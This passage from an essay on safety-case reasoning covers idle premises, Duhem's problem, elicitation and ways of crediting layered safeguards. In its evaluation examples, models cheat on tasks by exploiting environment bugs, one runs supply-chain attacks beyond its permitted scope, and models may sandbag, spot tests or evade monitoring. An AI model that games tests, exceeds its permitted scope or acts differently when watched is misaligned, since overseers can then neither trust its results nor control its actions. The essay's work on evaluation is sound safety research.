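In the example with two legs, neither leg is entirely idle, since adding the second reduces the doubt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But if each leg alone made the top claim certain, removing either one would change nothing, and both would count as idle under the deletion test. This seems to be a fault in testing one component at a time, which a reviewer can correct by repeating the test after removing other components. A spare leg will then make a difference once the other leg is removed, but the advisory board's meetings will make no difference whichever other claims the reviewer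 removes.

The claim about requests in English is also unnecessary only as long as the stronger claim, about every language, is true. If someone gets harmful help by asking in Welsh, the stronger claim is false, but the claim about English may still be true and could support a release restricted to English. Similarly, the tests of the braking software would become important if somebody found a mistake in the proof. They would not help if the mistake was in the specification, because that would undermine both the proof and the tests. The value of a backup therefore depends on how the part it backs up is likely to fail.

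Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have considered every credible doubt and are confident that none remains that could change the decision. A spare leg can help meet this standard, because a doubt about one leg no longer threatens the decision if the other leg is enough on its own. The authors have to label the leg as a spare, because core GSN and logical assessment would otherwise count it as required, and the argument would formally fail if someone defeated the spare, even with the main leg intact.

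The Opalinus Clay safety case offers "multiple arguments for safety". One is that the site complies with the regulator's objectives, and another is that its releases of radioactive material would be well below natural levels. A change in the regulations might defeat the compliance argument without affecting the comparison with nature, whereas an error in the predicted releases could damage both. Two reviewers judged the Opalinus Clay case the most compelling of three safety cases they read, though not necessarily because of the extra arguments.

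### Irrelevant premises in real safety cases

Those two reviewers helped write the 2006 paper by Greenwell and colleagues. They chose three of eight publicly available safety cases, read them independently and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then agreed on a final list, counting a fault only once if both had found it.

| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Final list |
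|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Of the 45 faults on the final lists, 16 were cases of "using the wrong reasons", in which the premises are not appropriate to the claim, and five were red herrings. These two kinds made up nearly half of the faults, and both could produce premises that the conclusion does not need.

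The count makes the problem look more varied than it was. Fifteen of the 16 instances of wrong reasons involved a single inference that recurs in the aircraft case, so counting each faulty inference once would give only two.

Reviewer A marked all five red herrings and reviewer B marked none. Judging by the figures, the reviewers agreed on only about 8 of the 45 faults, partly because reviewer A marked the repeated inference a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked every instance. Reviewer A also had more experience with logic and argument. The reviewers had picked cases that people without expert knowledge of the field could analyse, but they may still have called some premises irrelevant when a specialist would have understood their purpose.

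Greenwell and colleagues also examined five general lists of fallacies and produced a list of 33 for safety arguments. They put "irrelevant premise" and "verbose argument" under "diversionary arguments", which contain so much irrelevant material that they could distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. They list "unsupported assertions" and "omission of key evidence" under separate headings. A safety case can easily have both problems, with unnecessary claims drawing attention away from an unsupported claim that the conclusion depends on. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it.

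They planned to test whether the list made reviewers more accurate, using controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for faulty arguments. Graydon's later discussion of how well people spot fallacies in safety arguments still relied on the disagreement between these two reviewers. Graydon also pointed out that none of the seven kinds of fault they found is strictly a fault of logical form, so a proof checker would not be enough to catch them.

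Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, look for ways to automate the review of arguments because manual review needs expensive expertise. More recently, researchers have tried using language models as reviewers. Experiments in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) suggest that people still need to refine the models' reviews. To measure how often human or automated reviewers overlook claims that the conclusion does not need, researchers could plant some in a sound argument and ask the reviewers to strike them out.

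### Whether to remove idle claims

According to Holloway and Wasson, an irrelevant premise that a reviewer fails to notice does no great harm, as long as it does not otherwise affect the assessment. They worry much more about irrelevant reasoning, meaning a bad explanation of why the premises support the conclusion, which they consider very likely to be fatal to an argument. This seems right for a short argument, but in a long safety case irrelevant premises probably do affect the assessment, because reviewers have limited time and must spend some of it on each claim.

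Unneeded claims can also reassure people who should be worried. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a system. Unneeded claims make this easier, since a manager who sees hundreds of well-evidenced claims may not ask how many bear on the decision. Practitioners seem to have some sympathy for simpler arguments. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports on interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who suggested creating more direct safety arguments.

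The argument against pruning is that a safety case has readers besides the people who approve the system. Graydon points out that engineers use it when they change the system, and operators use it when they change their procedures. Both need to know how the designers expected people to use the system and which safety considerations seemed most important. A British military standard requires the safety case to record key decisions by the safety committee. Such a record may add no support for the top claim, but it could stop an engineer from removing a safeguard without knowing why it is there.

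Some material that looks like padding removes a real doubt. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse for Opalinus Clay. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the safety argument to include some of the scenarios that the panel had rejected, with the panel's reasons for rejecting them. Without these, a critic can object that the panel should have included one of the rejected scenarios.

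Authors can usually keep context without presenting it as support for the conclusion. GSN has a separate symbol for context, and a record of decisions can go in an appendix. A spare leg of the argument is worth keeping if the authors can name something that might defeat the main leg but not the spare. They can delete a claim if removing it would make no difference to the conclusion, whichever other claims the reviewer strikes. Before deleting a claim because it has no evidence, the authors should check that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If it does, deleting the claim will make the safety case look tidier but hide the gap from readers.

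## When a test bears on one claim rather than another

A safety case may depend heavily on a component that its tests barely check. A test result bears on a component if the probability of that result depends on whether the component is true, with the other components held fixed.

### Holding the other components fixed

In the invented example, component A is the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and component B is the claim that the filter works. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5 and the two are independent. Testers attack the model and filter together, and the system passes if they get no harmful help. A pass is certain if either component is true. If both are false, the testers still have a 0.2 chance of missing the problem. The probability of a pass is therefore:

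| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| B is true | 1 | 1 |
| B is false | 1 | 0.2 |

The model's ability affects the result of this whole-system test only if the filter is broken. In that case, a pass is five times as probable if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. The test therefore bears on claim A (the model lacks the ability) only if claim B (the filter works) is false, and on B only if A is false.

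The overall probability of a pass is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.80. Dividing each possibility's contribution to that total by 0.80 gives its probability after a pass.

| Possibility | Before | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Only A true | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Only B true | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Neither true | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The probability that at least one component is true rises from 0.75 to about 0.94, which supports the top claim. But A and B each rise only from 0.5 to 0.625. Passing the test makes it much less probable that both are false, but doesn't favour any one of the remaining three possibilities.

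Now suppose engineers examine the filter and find that it works. Only "both true" and "only B true" remain possible, and they are equally probable, so the probability of A falls back to 0.5. Because the filter is enough to explain the pass, the pass gives no reason to think the model is incapable. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If the engineers instead find that the filter is broken, the probability of A rises to 0.3125/0.375, or about 0.83.

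The testers can get the same 0.83 by switching the filter off before they attack. A pass is then certain if A is true and has a probability of 0.2 if A is false, whether or not B is true. This component test of A leaves the probability of B at 0.5. It raises the probability that at least one component is true to about 0.92, slightly less than the whole-system test does. The whole-system test is therefore better for a developer who only wants to know whether the assistant is safe, but testing with the filter off reveals much more about the model if the developer wants to know why the assistant is safe.

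A bad result with the filter off can support the claim that the filter works. If the whole system has passed and the testers then get harmful help from the unfiltered model, A is false, so the model's inability can't explain the earlier pass. The probability of B therefore rises from 0.625 to 0.83, assuming that luck in one test is independent of luck in the other.

The whole-system test also provides less evidence about the model when people already trust the filter. If B starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5, a pass raises A only to 0.52. If B starts at 0.1, a pass raises A to 0.78.

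The condition holds the other components fixed because people's beliefs about components are often connected. Suppose a reviewer thinks that careful developers usually get both the model and the filter right, while careless ones get both wrong. The reviewer gives "both true" and "neither true" a probability of 0.4 each, and the two mixed cases 0.1 each. The filter then passes a test of its own, which it had the same probabilities of passing as before, 1 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false. The probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and that of A from 0.5 to 0.70. The result supports A but does not bear on it, because once the reviewer knows whether the filter works, the result provides no further evidence about the model. All the support for A comes from the reviewer's untested opinion about developers.

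### Duhem's problem

Many of the claims behind a test result are harder to separate than a filter, which can be switched off. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

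Strevens illustrates the problem with the discovery of Neptune. In 1800 astronomers knew of seven planets. If there were no others, Newton's theory could not explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, the outermost. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and each calculated where an eighth would have to be. Immanuel Velikovsky defended his theory in a similar way, with much less success. He claimed that giant comets passing near the earth had caused the biblical miracles, and explained the lack of reports from the rest of the world by suggesting that humanity had repressed the memory. Both rescues replaced an auxiliary assumption to save a theory, so the form of the argument cannot explain why one was good science and the other was not.

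Philosophers usually discuss Duhem's problem in connection with failed predictions. In safety cases it also arises when a test goes well, because a reassuring result may depend on a false auxiliary assumption. The testers may have lacked skill, the grader may have missed harmful answers, or the developer may have changed the model after the test. Tests of ability also rest on the assumption that the testers got the model to show everything it can do (full elicitation). Full elicitation may require better prompts, extra tools, further training or more computing power.

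### What a low score shows

Suppose a model gets a low score on a test of a dangerous ability. Before the test, the claim that the model lacks the ability had a probability of 0.5, and the assumption that testing would fully elicit the model's abilities had an independent probability of 0.7. A low score is certain if the model lacks the ability. If it has the ability, the chance of a low score is 0.1 with full elicitation and 0.9 without.

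| Possibility | Before | Chance of a low score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable, full elicitation | 0.35 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Unable, poor elicitation | 0.15 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Able, full elicitation | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Able, poor elicitation | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

A low score supports one component of the argument and weakens another. It raises the probability that the claim of inability is true from 0.5 to about 0.75, but lowers the probability that elicitation was full from 0.7 to about 0.57, because poor elicitation can also produce a low score. If the developer relies on the same elicitation methods in ten other tests, the low score is also a reason to trust those tests a little less.

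A high score, by contrast, would show that the model has the ability and raise the probability of full elicitation to about 0.95.

Running the same test again may not help much. If poor elicitation always hid the ability, no number of low scores could rule out the possibility "able, poor elicitation", and confidence in the claim of inability could never rise above 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. Evidence about elicitation would be more useful. If the developer first raised confidence in full elicitation from 0.7 to 0.95, a single low score would raise confidence in the claim of inability to about 0.88.

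The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that elicitation measurably affects test results. It reports that raising the limit on the computing power available to AI agents changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. AISI has also compared ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

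How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes misuse by people from harm that an AI system causes autonomously. For misuse, evaluators need to do at least as well as a likely attacker. If the public will only have monitored access, evaluators can give themselves advantages, such as training the model further or using a version without safety training. For autonomous harm, they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done so. A low score that is good evidence against the risk of misuse could therefore be poor evidence against the risk of autonomous harm.

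### Blaming the less certain claim

Bayesians usually answer Duhem's problem with an approach Jon Dorling developed in 1979. They calculate the new probability of every claim after the test, as in the table for the low score. The change in each claim's probability measures how far the result supports or counts against it.

Strevens thinks the standard Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem is closer to a redescription of the problem than a solution. Under this approach, a theory is to blame if its probability falls a lot, but whether it falls depends on the probabilities someone chose beforehand. A hypothesis can become less probable even when it and an auxiliary assumption together predict a result correctly. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argues that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem cannot be solved.

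His own solution adds an assumption. Suppose a result contradicts the combination of a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption K, and affects each of them only by refuting that combination. The new probability of H is then:

P(H) × [1 − P(K | H)] / [1 − P(K | H) × P(H)]

On this formula, H and K each always become less probable unless they were already certain. In typical cases, the less probable of the two loses more probability. This fits the historical examples. Astronomers were nearly certain of Newton's theory and less certain that they had found every planet, so the theory survived. Few people found Velikovsky's theory probable to begin with.

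Suppose H, the claim that the assistant's filter stops every harmful answer, has a probability of 0.9, and K, the claim that an automated grader never reports a harmless answer as harmful, has an independent probability of 0.6. The grader then reports a harmful answer, so H and K cannot both be true. By Strevens's formula, the probability of H falls to 0.78 and that of K falls to 0.13. A developer who trusted the filter would conclude that the grader had probably made a mistake.

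That conclusion depends on the added assumption, which holds if the report is equally probable in each of the three remaining cases, but it might not be. Suppose a leaking filter would always produce such a report, while an unreliable grader with a perfect filter would produce a false one only a fifth of the time. H then falls to 0.42 and K to 0.35, so the developer should now think the filter is more likely than not to leak. Before using the formula to excuse a bad result, engineers should check how probable that result would be under each explanation.

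Independence is also a strong assumption. Strevens points out that hypotheses and their auxiliary assumptions become connected through shared tests. If a grader proves unreliable, every claim that depended on its earlier reports loses some support. A developer who blames the grader for one bad result has to reconsider the good results from the same grader.

People can reasonably start with different probabilities, so a developer may blame the grader while a regulator blames the filter. In this example, they can settle most of the disagreement by reading the answer the grader reported.

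### Using one claim to measure another

Glymour's 1980 book, which includes the chapter *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, presents a different approach called bootstrapping. It uses some hypotheses to deduce instances of others from the evidence, without assigning probabilities to any of them. This counts as a test only if different evidence could have contradicted the hypothesis being tested.

A developer could use this approach to test the claim that a filter lets through no more than 5 per cent of harmful requests, without looking inside the filter. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 40 per cent of such requests with the filter off, and to 2 per cent with it on. The developer assumes that the second rate equals the first multiplied by the share of requests that the filter lets through. That share is then 0.02/0.40, or 5 per cent, which agrees with the claim. If the second rate had been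 8 per cent, the calculated share would have been 20 per cent, and the claim would have failed. The developer needs both measurements to test the claim about the filter.

This method explains why some results leave a component untested. If the model gives no harmful answers even with the filter off, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and the developer learns nothing about the filter. The method also gives no support to an irrelevant conjunct, such as a claim about model theft, because nobody can deduce anything about theft from these rates.

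The main weakness of the deduction is that it depends on the hypothesis behind it being true. A filter might let through 20 per cent of harmful requests, most of which the model would refuse anyway. If the model answered only a tenth of them, the system would still give harmful answers to 2 per cent of all harmful requests. The assumption about multiplying the rates would then be false, and the filter would be letting through four times as many harmful requests as it seemed to. The developer could test the assumption separately by counting the requests in the filter's logs.

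Bootstrapping also needs hypotheses that connect the evidence to the component precisely enough to calculate something. Nobody has a reliable equation linking test scores to a model's goals, for example.

### Whether the test would have found the mistake

Mayo's severe tests offer another way to isolate a component. A severe test is one that would probably refute a claim if the claim were false. On her blog, Error Statistics, Mayo treats all the Bayesian measures of support as measures of how well a claim fits the data. She considers a good fit insufficient because a poor test may produce one whether or not the claim is true.

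In the invented example, suppose the model has the dangerous ability, so that A is false. The whole-system test has a 0.8 chance of revealing the ability if the filter is broken and no chance if it works. The component test, which is run with the filter switched off, has a 0.8 chance in either case. It is therefore a more severe test of A, and a developer can see this without deciding how probable A was beforehand.

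In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), Mayo argues that Bayesian reconstructions do not solve Duhem's problem, although scientists often do. She says they do so by testing auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis, using the different patterns of error that each would cause. Engineers could test elicitation this way by training several models to hide a known ability and then checking how often their methods bring it out. If the methods nearly always succeeded, a low score from a new model would be better evidence that it lacks the ability. The engineers would still need to argue that the new model would not hide its abilities more effectively than the ones trained to do so.

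The discovery of the Higgs boson shows how well a test can bear on one claim rather than another when scientists have suitable instruments. For *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) used questionnaires and interviews to learn what particle physicists believed before and after the announcement in July 2012. A few months before the first evidence, physicists were still rather undecided about whether the predicted particle would be found. Two detectors then each recorded a signal that known processes had only about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing. Mättig and Stöltzner think that earlier precision experiments, and the methods they helped establish, kept Duhem's problem "at bay".

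Even this result supported one claim more than another. Physicists quickly agreed that they had found a Higgs boson, but they needed more precise measurements to test whether it was the one predicted by the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, because some rival theories predicted particles with only slightly different properties.

One objection to severe testing is that an improbable claim can pass a severe test. In the earlier medical example, the claim that someone is ill seems to pass a fairly severe test when the result is positive, although illness remains improbable. Mayo's supporters can fairly reply that severity measures how thoroughly a claim has been tested, not how probable it is, but someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know both.

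Separate tests of auxiliary assumptions raise another difficulty, because they have auxiliary assumptions of their own. In *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, Wheeler replies to Mayo that "no one has a well developed solution to Duhem's problem". This seems right if a solution has to work for every possible group of claims, but safety engineers only need to separate the particular claims that a decision depends on. For example, switching off a filter removes one explanation of a clean result. It does not prove that the testers were skilled, but another test can check their skill.

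The three approaches recommend much the same practice in simple cases and disagree most when no component test is available. A Bayesian can still calculate a probability for the component from the priors, while Glymour would have nothing to deduce and Mayo would say that nobody had tested the component. For a safety case, it seems best to report the Bayesian figure with a warning that it comes largely from the priors.

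### Whether the test measures the right thing

Testers can isolate a component and still measure the wrong property. Evaluators of AI systems run this risk whenever they replace a dangerous task with a safer proxy. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Barnett and Thiergart explain that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task if failure at the proxy is to show that a model cannot do the dangerous one. Otherwise, a model might fail the proxy but cause the harm by a route that the evaluators did not anticipate, just as someone who fails a map-reading test may still reach a city by following road signs. Evaluators may be able to justify their proxies for misuse if they understand the threats as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify proxies for AI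 systems that act autonomously, since such systems may use methods that would not occur to a human.

They want regulators to make developers publish and justify assumptions like these, and outside experts to review the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they think people should not draw any conclusion about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests. This seems too strict as a rule about evidence, because in the low-score example the probability that the model lacked the ability rose from 0.5 to 0.75 even though full elicitation was far from certain. The rule is more reasonable for decisions about release, since a probability of 0.75 that the model lacks an ability would be much too low if that ability could cause serious harm.

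A June 2026 evaluation shows how much can depend on what a score is meant to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

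| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

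Suppose a safety case claimed that the model could not complete software projects that take a skilled person several weeks. The estimate of 11.3 hours would support this claim, while 270 hours, almost seven 40-hour working weeks, would count against it. Scoring cheating as failure helps avoid overstating a model's abilities, but a safety case needs to avoid understating them, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

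The same attempts are much clearer evidence about a different claim, that the model keeps to the rules of a task. They count against it however METR scores them. (METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.)

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's stated reasons therefore did not depend on the time-horizon estimates. A safety case that cited the evaluation would need to make clear that the support came from this other evidence, some of which OpenAI had supplied.

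METR's remarks about the model's conduct raise Duhem's problem again. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported undesirable behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed far less undesirable behaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A clean record would support the claim that the model behaves well but weaken the claim that the monitoring works, just as a low score weakens the assumption that the model's capabilities were fully elicited.

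Checking how each score came about can help protect construct validity. AISI manually reviews transcripts for its published capability evaluations so that cheating does not inflate the results. It found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, but knows of no successful attempt that affected a result it reported. This supports the assumption that the scores measure real ability. However, reviewers may miss kinds of cheating they don't recognise, and AISI expects more capable models to be harder to catch.

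### Testing a model without its safeguards

In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which it had switched off the cyber classifiers of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. These safeguards are designed to block harmful cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

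This result is strong evidence against a claim that Astra, without its classifiers, would stay within the permitted scope in such simulations. It does not show whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks, because the test was run without them. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but describing a safeguard's purpose does not test whether it works. OpenAI says AISI disabled the classifiers in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol for a similar reason, "to measure underlying capability".

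The result could still make a later test of the classifiers more informative. Suppose AISI repeated the simulations ten times with the classifiers on and saw no completed attack. The table shows how likely that outcome would be if the classifiers had no effect, assuming the reported rates are exact and the runs are independent.

| Model | Attack rate without classifiers | Chance of ten clean runs if the classifiers do nothing |
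|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 100% |

To test a safeguard, developers need a model that would cause the harm if the safeguard were absent. Ten runs with Astra without an attack would be good evidence that the classifiers had an effect. The same result with GPT-5.5 would not be evidence of this, because that model would not have attacked even without the classifiers.

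### From the test to the real world

A result can bear on the right component under test conditions but not in deployment. The claim that the result will also hold in deployment is a separate component and needs its own support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, does not establish reliability across settings. It adds that readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

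The main limitation of AISI's simulations was that Astra might have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was not real. The model might attack more readily when it believes nobody will suffer, or behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and bases this on earlier incidents as well as the transcripts. Those incidents bear directly on whether behaviour carries over from tests, which further runs of the same simulation could not establish.

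A test that AISI reported in December 2026 shows how many ways a test can differ from its target. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to break in.

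Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons why the real world might be harder for the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In other ways, the test could underestimate the models, because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might improve their performance. AISI describes the results as showing minimum capabilities.

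Which of these differences matters depends on the claim. Someone who argues that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into such a network has to show that it would still have failed with a larger budget or better tools. To argue that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into real companies, one has to show that it would have succeeded against a security team and without the configuration mistake. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes do refute the narrower claim that it cannot break into Zero Energy under the conditions AISI used, because that is what AISI tested.

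## Methods for dividing a result among components

A safeguard's contribution to a good outcome is how much worse the outcome would have been without it. This is different from how strongly the outcome supports the claim about that safeguard, which depends on how probable the outcome would have been if the claim were false.

Suppose an AI assistant has a filter, refusal training (which teaches the model to decline harmful requests) and a log of conversations that staff read afterwards. Testers make harmful requests with different combinations of these safeguards in place and count how many requests get harmful help. To test without refusal training, they use a copy of the model saved before it.

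| Safeguards in place | Attempts that end in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Filter | 10% |
| Refusal training | 20% |
| Both | 8% |

Adding the log doesn't change any of these rates. The whole system therefore reduces harm by 72 percentage points.

If refusal training is already in place, the filter reduces harm from 20 to 8 per cent, a contribution of 12 points. How strongly this result supports a 12-point effect depends partly on the number of attempts. The best-fitting alternative explanation is that the filter does nothing and the rate is 14 per cent with or without it. With 50 attempts in each condition, the observed rates are about 5 times as probable if the filter has the 12-point effect as if it has none, and with 100 they are about 22 times as probable.

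To judge whether a component's contribution supports a claim about it, a developer therefore needs a precise claim, a rival claim to compare it with, the number of attempts and a reason to think that nothing else changed between the conditions. The wording of the claim can matter a great deal. On its own, the filter prevents 70 of the 80 harmful outcomes in every 100 attempts, or 87.5 per cent. That is a large contribution, but it would be slight evidence against a claim that the filter prevents 95 per cent of them, and strong evidence against that claim if there were enough attempts.

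Evidence can also support a claim about a component that contributed nothing to the result. If nobody tries to misuse the assistant for a month, the filter contributes nothing to that month's clean record, but earlier tests may still support the claim that it works.

### Switching off one safeguard at a time

Machine-learning researchers call this method ablation. They test the full system, then retest it with each safeguard removed in turn while the others stay in place. This needs only one more test condition than there are safeguards. In the example, removing the filter raises harm from 8 to 20 per cent, so the filter gets credit for 12 percentage points. Removing refusal training raises harm to 10 per cent, so refusal training gets credit for 2 points.

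Together these figures account for only 14 of the 72 points. If each safeguard acts on an attempt in the same way whether or not the other is present, then out of every 100 attempts both would stop 58, only the filter would stop 12, and only refusal training would stop 2. The 58 are another case of overdetermination. Ablation credits neither safeguard with them, because when either is removed, the other still stops them.

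Small contributions also take more attempts to detect. With 100 attempts in each condition, the results for refusal training are only 1.1 times as probable if it has a 2-point effect as if it has none. The testers would need about 2,500 attempts in each condition to raise this likelihood ratio to 22, the ratio they got for the filter with 100.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, report an ablation of a real safeguard. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgment, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They used it to guard a small open language model and tested the model on 720 prompts that two benchmarks label harmful. The model answered 73.2 per cent of them without protection and 2.4 per cent with Jev as a simple input filter.

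In a tiered version of the system, Jev blocks prompts with high scores, passes those with low scores, and reviews the model's answers to the rest. This system answered 5.6 per cent of the harmful prompts with output review and 6.5 per cent without it, so the review accounts for a reduction of seven prompts, or less than one percentage point. But it checked answers to only 36 of the 720 harmful prompts, because Jev or the model had already stopped most of the others and a few had passed on low scores. The small reduction is a reason to doubt that this system needs the review, but it is weak evidence of how well the review would work if it had more answers to check.

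The review also raised the share of harmless prompts that the system refused from 1.6 to 4.0 per cent, which a division of the harm alone would leave out. (Cognetti and Krishnamachari count any reply that they don't detect as a refusal as an answer. They checked 40 answers from the unprotected model by hand and found harmful content in 34.)

### Testing each safeguard alone

Testers can instead start with no safeguards and add one at a time, which needs the same number of conditions. The filter then gets credit for 70 points and refusal training for 60. These add up to 130 points, far more than the 72 the system achieves, because this method double-counts the 58 attempts that either safeguard would stop on its own.

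Testing safeguards one at a time doesn't show how much they overlap. The filter alone lets through an eighth of the attempts that would otherwise cause harm, and refusal training alone lets through a quarter. If their failures were independent, the two together would let through 1/32 of those attempts, or 2.5 per cent of all attempts. The actual figure is 8 per cent of all attempts, because those that get past one safeguard are more likely to get past the other.

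In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured seven AI safeguards separately, in some pairs and all together. Their attacks succeeded against the unprotected model 74 per cent of the time. One safeguard, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers, reduced this to 3 per cent on its own, so they also tested the other six without it.

| The six weaker safeguards | Attack success |
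|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, measured together | 57% |

The prediction counts a harmful request as successful only if it got past all six safeguards when each was tested separately. Together, the safeguards achieved less than half the predicted improvement over the best single one. Overlap doesn't explain the shortfall, because the prediction already accounts for requests that defeat several safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the attacks adapt to whatever system they face, and that some safeguards change what later ones receive.

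Interactions also affected harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them caused a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused those 60 and another 23 that had been answered in every separate test.

A safeguard's effect also depends on the model it protects. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences one at a time on six open models. PriorityGoal was the most effective defence on a DeepSeek model, where it reduced the acceptance of unsafe requests from 18.1 to 7.5 per cent, but on a Llama model it raised acceptance from 7.5 to 25.6 per cent. A developer who moved this defence to a new model couldn't rely on the earlier results.

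### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of safeguards. A safeguard's "main effect" is its average effect across the settings of the other safeguards. The filter reduces harm by 70 points without refusal training and by 12 points with it, so its main effect is 41 points. Refusal training reduces harm by 60 points without the filter and by 2 points with it, so its main effect is 31 points. The design also shows how the safeguards interact, since each one's effect is 58 points smaller when the other is present.

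The main drawback is the number of conditions to test. Two safeguards need four conditions, and each additional safeguard doubles the number, so ten would need 1,024. Engineers can test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations if they assume that complicated interactions are negligible, but given the 23 unexpected refusals, that assumption may be risky for AI safeguards.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an AI agent, including planning, tool use and memory. The study measured task performance, not safety, but it shows what ablation can miss. On school maths problems, an agent with all five parts got 24 per cent right, and removing planning raised this to 42 per cent. An ablation would therefore suggest that planning lowers the score by 18 points, but its Shapley value, a weighted average of its effect across combinations, was a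 loss of about 6 points. Some parts that were harmful alone were useful in particular combinations. With only 100 questions per combination, the individual scores are rather uncertain.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers can rank the parts of a system without running a new test for each ranking if they have a model of how the parts' failures combine. A part's Birnbaum importance is the probability that the system fails when the part fails, minus the probability that the system fails when the part works perfectly. In the example, 20 per cent of attempts end in harm if the filter always fails and none do if it works perfectly, so the filter's importance is 20 percentage points. The importance of refusal training is 10 percentage points.

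Birnbaum importance is higher than the ablation figure because it compares a failed safeguard with a perfect one, whereas ablation compares a failed safeguard with the developer's imperfect one. Birnbaum importance shows where a given improvement would help most. For example, upgrading the filter to stop another tenth of the attempts that get past refusal training would prevent 2 more harmful outcomes in every 100 attempts. The measure does not show which safeguard would be easiest to upgrade.

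Fussell-Vesely importance is roughly the share of system failures to which a part's failure contributes. In the example, harm occurs only if both safeguards miss an attempt, so each scores 100 per cent. The measure can't rank two safeguards that back each other up, but it is more useful when there are several routes to harm. If another 2 per cent of attempts caused harm by a route that neither safeguard covered, both would score 80 per cent, and a safeguard meant to cover that route would score 20 per cent.

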